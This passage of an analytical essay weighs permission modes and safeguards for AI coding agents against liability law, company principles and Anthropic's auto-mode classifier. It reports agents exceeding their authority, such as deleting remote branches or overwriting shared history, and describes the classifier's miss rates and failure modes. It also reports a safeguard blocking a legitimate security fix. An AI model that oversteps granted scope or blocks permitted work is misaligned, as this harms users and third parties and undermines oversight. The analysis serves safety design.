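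Users of agents can also switch products more easily. A driver who disliked the interlock could buy an older car, at some expense, and a trader could find a foreign broker and trust it with her money, but the freelancer can install another company's agent in a few minutes. If that agent is more accident-prone and she runs it without safeguards, the first developer's limit has made her clients less safe.

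The better a forced safeguard works, the more users a developer can lose to other products and still reduce total losses. Suppose a developer forces a safeguard on many freelancers with the original figures, and some switch to a rival agent and run it in bypass mode. For each user who stays, auto mode prevents $19.58 of expected loss per session, and prompts prevent $2.99 if they work as well as they did in Anthropic's study. Each user who leaves for an agent with twice the disaster rate adds $22 of expected loss per session. The table shows how many can leave before total losses rise, ignoring the value of anyone's time.

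| Disaster rate of the rival agent | Share who can leave if the developer imposes auto mode | Share who can leave if it imposes prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Any | Any |
| Twice as high | 47% | 12% |
| Five times as high | 18% | 3% |
| Ten times as high | 9% | 1.5% |

A developer could therefore impose auto mode, lose a fair number of users, and still do more good than harm, but compulsory prompts could do more harm than good if even a few users left for a much worse agent. The developer can count how many affected users stop using its product after the change, but it would probably have to ask them what they use instead.

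## What law and company policy already require

A developer that lets the freelancer decline a safeguard keeps her as a customer, but it may be liable for what her agent then destroys. American courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades in lawsuits over machines whose buyers turned down an optional safety device.

### When the buyer says no

In 1988 a colleague reversed a school bus into Concetta Scarangella, a bus driver, in their employer's parking yard. The manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounded whenever a bus went into reverse, but the employer hadn't bought it. Scarangella sued the manufacturer, arguing that a bus without the alarm was defective. The New York Court of Appeals ruled against her in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999).

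The employer's president had refused the alarm because "it screams", and he parked the buses in a residential neighbourhood where people were already complaining about noise. He told his drivers to be careful and sound the ordinary horn instead.

Manufacturers normally answer for a dangerous design because they are better placed than buyers to discover what is wrong with it. The court held that the buyer is better placed, and the manufacturer escapes liability, if three conditions are met:

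1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the safety device is on offer.
2. The product has some normal uses in which it isn't unreasonably dangerous without the device.
3. The buyer can weigh the benefits and risks of going without the device for the use it has in mind.

The bus company met all three conditions, as the court explained in *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc.* (2009). It had long experience with school buses and knew about the alarm. Its buses reversed only in the yard, away from schoolchildren. It could also judge better than a manufacturer whether the noise would cause more trouble than the alarm was worth.

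Scarangella's claim failed because of her employer's choice, although she had declined nothing herself. Under Millum and Bromwich's account of consent, nobody can waive another person's claim. The court avoided this objection by treating the expert buyer's decision as a reason to think the bus wasn't defective, rather than as a waiver. Scarangella was still worse off, because workers' compensation law barred her from suing her employer directly.

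The New York Court of Appeals extended this protection in 2019 in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* Elias Fasolas rented a small loader for two days and died when a tree came through the open front of its cab. The rental company had bought the loader without an optional door kit, which cost about $800 to $1,000. A jury awarded $1 million and put half the fault on the manufacturer and its distributor. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial for those two. It held that the three conditions can protect a manufacturer even if the buyer rents the machine to others and faces no danger itself.

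Judge Rivera dissented. She thought the renter was the person best placed to weigh the risk, and that nobody had shown he knew enough to do so. Her objection applies strongly to the freelancer's clients, who also depend on a safeguard that someone else declined and can't make extra backups against a danger they have never heard of.

Manufacturers don't always win under the New York test. Samuel Passante fell from a loading ramp when a truck drove off too soon. His employer had declined a device that locks trucks to the dock. But the ramp's manufacturer had vividly described such accidents in its sales brochure and warned that the usual wheel wedges didn't prevent them. The court let Passante's claim go ahead because the manufacturer and the seller hadn't shown that the ramp was reasonably safe in normal use without the lock. Judge Smith dissented, arguing that the second condition requires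 only that some normal uses be safe, and that even the cheapest lock would have raised the price by more than half.

The first condition can fail too. In another appeal, published by the New York courts, a truck buyer testified that he "didn't know" he could have had a backup alarm, which left his knowledge open to dispute.

But courts don't demand much proof that a buyer made an informed choice. In *Parks v. Ariens Company* (2016), decided by the Eighth Circuit, a man had died when his riding mower rolled over onto him. The dealer couldn't remember telling him about the optional roll bar and had thrown away that year's sales forms. But he testified that he discussed the roll bar with every customer, and nobody produced evidence that he hadn't done so with this buyer. The court, predicting how Iowa's courts would rule, accepted this and found for the manufacturer. Faden and Beauchamp would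 also want to know whether the buyer had understood the danger.

### Courts that disagree

Some states don't let a manufacturer leave safety to the buyer. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.* (1972), a punch press had crushed the hand of a boy working for the company that owned it. The New Jersey Supreme Court thought the only way to make sure a machine has the guard it needs is to require the manufacturer to install it, since buyers are too haphazard about doing so.

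In *Bilotta v. Kelley Co., Inc.* (1984), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied this reasoning to an optional safety device. Albert Bilotta, a day labourer, suffered brain damage when a forklift tipped onto him at a loading dock. The manufacturer sold a "panic stop" that would have caught the falling ramp, but did not offer it for the warehouse's cheaper model. The court ordered a new trial on liability because the jury had received faulty instructions, but it refused to let manufacturers shift the risk to knowledgeable buyers. It reasoned that otherwise a whole industry might sell dangerous machines and offer every safety device as an extra.

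The Minnesota court accepted that the opposite rule could be justified for multi-use equipment if the device would interfere with uses that don't need it. The Eighth Circuit thought even this was too strict, because it would make some buyers pay for equipment they had no use for.

*When Buyers Choose and Manufacturers Pay*, a survey the law firm FBT Gibbons wrote for defence lawyers, sorts the states into three groups. The last column of the table applies each group's approach to the freelancer, assuming a court would treat an agent like a machine.

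| Approach | States that FBT Gibbons lists | Likely question about bypass mode |
|---|---|---|
| A knowledgeable buyer may decline the device | New York, Iowa, Missouri, Indiana | Did the freelancer know the risk well enough to judge it for her own work? |
| The court weighs the risks and benefits of the design | Michigan, among others | Would a better safeguard have prevented a foreseeable loss at reasonable cost? |
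| The manufacturer can't delegate safety | New Jersey, Minnesota, Alabama | Is the agent reasonably safe as supplied? |

FBT Gibbons wants more courts to adopt the first approach, which favours its clients. Under the second, the result depends on the safeguard. If prompts stopped as few dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did, they would cost the freelancer $5 a session and prevent $2.99 of loss, so a developer could reasonably let her refuse them. Auto mode would do much better in the same comparison.

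The Minnesota exception also applies differently to different safeguards. Prompts interfere with most of an agent's many uses, so a developer could probably make them optional even in Minnesota. An automatic backup before the agent deletes a database interferes with almost nothing, so a developer would find it much harder to justify selling that as an extra.

### Who knows the risk better

The developer would probably satisfy the second condition of the New York test, because bypass mode is reasonably safe on a practice project in an isolated environment, and Judge Smith would require no more than that. But developers should be careful about what they write. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes skipping all permission prompts as "unsafe in most situations". A court could count that phrase against the developer, much as the New York court counted the brochure against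 the ramp's manufacturer and seller.

The other two conditions depend on what the freelancer knows. Like the man who bought the mower, who knew his slopes better than any manufacturer could, she knows which database her agent can reach, whether a backup exists and what her client would lose. But she doesn't know how often agents destroy databases, and she can't learn it from her own work, since 1,000 sessions without an accident prove little. The bus company's president had been in the business for more than 30 years, and no user has comparable experience with a model released last month.

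A developer that has the figure can close this gap by showing it to the freelancer. The New York test therefore favors developers that disclose honestly, because a developer that has told users the odds can argue that they were in a position to decide. The test may also favor developers that disclose only as a formality, since a court that accepted a dealer's usual practice as proof might accept a log showing that the freelancer scrolled past a warning.

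In the alarm and roll bar examples, the buyers never had the safety device, whereas an agent usually arrives with its safeguards on and the user turns them off by choosing bypass mode. According to In Compliance Magazine, if a manufacturer can foresee that users will take a guard off a machine and never put it back, an injured person can argue that the manufacturer should have made the guard permanent or at least hard to remove. Anthropic could hardly call the use of bypass mode unforeseeable, since it reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start that way. But the legal scholar David Owen, quoted in the magazine, calls the law on optional safety devices "muddled and quite sparse".

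All these people suffered physical injuries, and an American court may not extend the same rules to a lost database. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product chiefly as a tangible thing, so software may not count. The Restatement also treats purely economic losses differently from injuries. Steenson (1998) notes in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* that in Minnesota the purchaser of goods could sue for economic damage, while other people had to show physical injury. Under such a rule, the freelancer's clients would have no product liability claim against the developer, however badly it had designed the agent.

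### Liability that no contract can remove

The Restatement limits developers' ability to avoid these arguments by making users accept all the risk in the terms of service. Under its section on disclaimers and waivers, the seller of a new product can't use a contract to defeat an otherwise valid claim for harm to persons. If an agent that controls a heating system injures its owner, a clause in which she promised not to sue doesn't protect the developer.

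The section protects people, not their files or income. A contract may well be able to exclude liability for those losses, especially between businesses. According to Sophia, an online course provider, courts have allowed clear and specific disclaimers outside consumer cases, though they disagree about commercial contracts that exclude strict liability (liability without proof of fault). The freelancer may therefore be unable to recover her own $20,000 if she accepted such a clause. Her clients never accepted it, so it shouldn't bind them, but they would still need a legal ground for suing the developer.

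The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and counts software as a product. According to Pliauskaite (2024) in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, this includes AI systems and software that runs as an online service. Free open-source software falls outside the directive unless someone supplies it commercially. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Developers update their agents often, so courts may have to decide when an updated agent becomes a new product.

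The directive forbids any contract that limits this liability towards the injured person. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but the manufacturer still owes full compensation if somebody else was partly at fault. Suppose the freelancer's brother keeps the only copy of his family photographs on her laptop, and a defective agent in bypass mode deletes his photographs and hers. The developer could argue that her choice of mode should reduce what it owes her, but her choice couldn't reduce what it owes him.

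Mill would recognise this division, but the directive leaves out most of the losses in the freelancer's case:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent causes a physical injury | Yes |
| It deletes the freelancer's family photographs | Yes, but her own fault may reduce the payment |
| It deletes a database she uses for work | No, because the data are for professional use |
| It deletes her client's production database | No, for the same reason |
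| It leaks a stranger's address | Not the leak itself, only a resulting injury, which can include medically recognised psychological harm |
| It wastes money on a bad purchase | No, unless the money was lost through one of the kinds of damage covered |

Other laws may fill some of these gaps. The directive leaves contract claims, fault-based claims and data protection law in place, and the stranger could perhaps rely on data protection law. But whether the client can recover the $200,000, the largest loss in the example, depends on national law and any contracts the client has signed.

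The directive doesn't protect customers who only lose money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, an American bank that leaves its AI agent's losses with the client. The directive does cover companies that sell another firm's agent under their own brand, because they count as manufacturers.

For the losses it does cover, the directive helps victims who can't prove what went wrong. A court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. It must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the victim shows that the claim is likely to be true but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer may then try to rebut the presumption. These rules weaken one of Shavell's reasons for setting limits in advance, which is that people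 who cause harm may escape a lawsuit.

The directive has no specific rule on optional safeguards. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider its instructions and foreseeable uses, among other things. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. That could matter for auto mode, which developers offer because it blocks dangerous actions. Failing to block a single deletion would hardly prove a defect, though, if the developer had told users how often the check fails.

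The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive and then withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about bringing such rules back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system.

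### Acting through someone else

Agency law has long set rules for people who act through others. The person who gives the instructions is the principal, and the one who carries them out is the agent. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. A person who hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs, but any principal can be liable for carelessness in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent.

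The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. On that view, if the freelancer's agent wipes a database, she has wiped it herself using a tool, and her clients can sue her if she was careless. If courts instead treated the software like an employee, she would be liable for its careless acts even if she had supervised it well. Either way, she can't defend herself by saying that the agent made the decision.

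If the freelancer is an independent contractor, hiring her doesn't normally make the client liable to people whose addresses leak from its database. They would have to show that the client itself was careless, for example by giving her access to records she didn't need.

Human agents also remain liable for wrongs they commit on instructions. A removal worker who smashes a neighbour's fence because his customer told him to is still liable for the damage. Agents must obey their principals' lawful instructions, but they have no duty to wrong other people. This supports a limit on the proxy model described by Clatterbuck and colleagues, because even a perfectly loyal human proxy would have to refuse some orders, and would risk his own money if he didn't. Software has no money to lose, so somebody else has to supply the reason to refuse. The developer is the obvious candidate because it decides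 what the agent will refuse to do.

### The companies' principles and settings

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published principles for how their models should behave, and both documents are close to Mill on this question. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that when someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise say that models should respect a user's right to take risks that fall mainly on the user, while offering safety advice. They call for more caution when the danger is much greater, particularly if the user plans to harm other people.

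Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies also address harm to others. Under Anthropic's policy, Claude should consider, among other factors, whether a risk falls only on people who have consented to it. By that standard, Claude should treat the freelancer's own notes differently from her client's database, even if she has chosen the same mode for both. Claude should also be especially careful about destructive actions, since pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. Under OpenAI's principles, agents should keep to an agreed scope and avoid side effects the user wouldn't want.

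Neither document contains a rule for when to impose a permission prompt on a user who has turned prompts off. Both guide a model's judgement, and a model can misjudge a situation or fail to follow its principles. In the tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, agents exceeded their authority in about a fifth of runs. The companies therefore also build limits into the software around the model, and these limits vary more than the principles do.

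| Product | Automated check on offer | Can the user turn off routine prompts? | What remains in the boldest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode | Yes | Prompts before it deletes certain critical folders |
| Codex | Auto-review | Yes | No prompts and no sandbox |
| ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode | None that Michael and Roesner describe | They found no way to do so | Approval for each action covered by a permission policy |

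So the programming agents, which can usually do the most damage, also let users remove the most checks. Programmers' better knowledge of their tools might help satisfy the first of New York's conditions, but it doesn't protect their clients.

### Auto mode as a partial override

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions in August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on its main individual and team plans. A user can leave the mode with a keyboard shortcut. While she is in it, the software suspends some permissions she wrote, such as a rule letting any Python program run without a prompt, because a rule that broad would let the agent avoid auto mode's check. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still work. The broad rules take effect again when she leaves auto mode.

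The August change preserved users' choices of mode but not all their rules. About 48% of active command-line users had a rule broad enough for auto mode to set aside. Some of them had presumably never chosen a default mode, so the software began checking commands they had explicitly exempted. By the definition used here, Anthropic overrode these users, though very mildly, since it notified them of the new mode and they could leave it in a second.

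Users can get around hard denies, the actions that auto mode never approves, in the same way, unless their employer has prevented it. Administrators can set the default for their organisation and add actions that no employee may approve in auto mode. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

Anthropic's check lets the agent read and search files without approval. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder, because users can review those edits with version control, which keeps a history of changes. Users who haven't set up version control have less protection than the design assumes. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a checking model called a classifier. A fast first pass flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them.

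The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development, and the agent tried to delete them from the remote server. Auto mode should block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

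Users can adjust parts of the check by naming the servers and services they trust, changing the list of more than twenty kinds of blocked action, and adding exceptions. The freelancer can therefore stay in the mode without accepting Anthropic's judgement entirely.

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the first pass alone and for both passes together:

| Error | First pass only | Both passes |
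|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed a real overreaching action (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an invented attempt to leak data (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the second pass cuts the number of mistaken blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number", but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of staged commands, and the 11% it missed falls within that range.

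In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but had taken the user's words to permit more than they did. A user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, hadn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. O'Neill's point that people consent to an action only under some description applies here almost exactly. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost.

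If auto mode missed 17% of the freelancer's disasters, it would prevent $18.26 of the $22 she and her clients expect to lose per session. Her chance of losing the database in a year would fall from 18% to about 3%. Anthropic says the mode is much better than having no prompts, but may be worse for someone who actually examines every action.

By choosing between one pass and two, Anthropic has also chosen a level of risk for every user. Suppose the freelancer's sessions contain 25 harmless actions each. Using the first pass alone, which is the stricter check, would prevent another $2.29 of expected loss per session and add about two mistaken blocks. At $60 an hour, the stricter check would be worthwhile for her and her clients together if each extra block took less than about 68 seconds of her time. If only her own losses count, the limit is about 6 seconds. A developer could reasonably use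 the stricter check on production databases and the looser one elsewhere.

### Getting a limit lifted

Users can usually resolve a mistaken block themselves. After a refusal, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user for permission. If the user agrees, that counts as authorisation unless auto mode never approves that action. After repeated blocks, the program returns to manual approval. If the agent is running with no one to ask, the program stops instead, so a job left running overnight may be unfinished in the morning.

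Other limits don't depend on the permission mode. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a programmer describes asking Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in a product he works on. It found one with a simple fix, and then a safeguard against misuse stopped the work. He couldn't switch the safeguard off, because it is meant to prevent attacks on other people's systems and Claude couldn't verify that this system was his.

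Anthropic has a programme that lets security professionals apply for an exemption. According to the programmer, applicants wait several business days for an answer, must provide an identity document and must give up any special arrangement that limits how long Anthropic keeps their data. Anthropic may still refuse. He didn't apply, and instead used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download and run, to confirm the problem and help fix it.

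His complaint is only one case, written in anger, but the safeguard seems to have achieved nothing here. It delayed a repair and drove a legitimate user to a less restricted model. He also argues that criminals use such models from the start. That point is weaker, because a limit can still be worth having if it stops less determined criminals or denies criminals the most capable model.

An identity check also has limits. A passport shows who the programmer is, which may deter him from misusing the model, but it doesn't show that he has the right to test a particular system. He could prove that within minutes by placing a code chosen by Anthropic on the server, as website owners do to prove that they control a domain. This test wouldn't suit every case, because someone who has broken into a server could pass it too. But it would spare many users a wait of several days, and it would check for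 the right to test, which is what matters to the people the safeguard protects.
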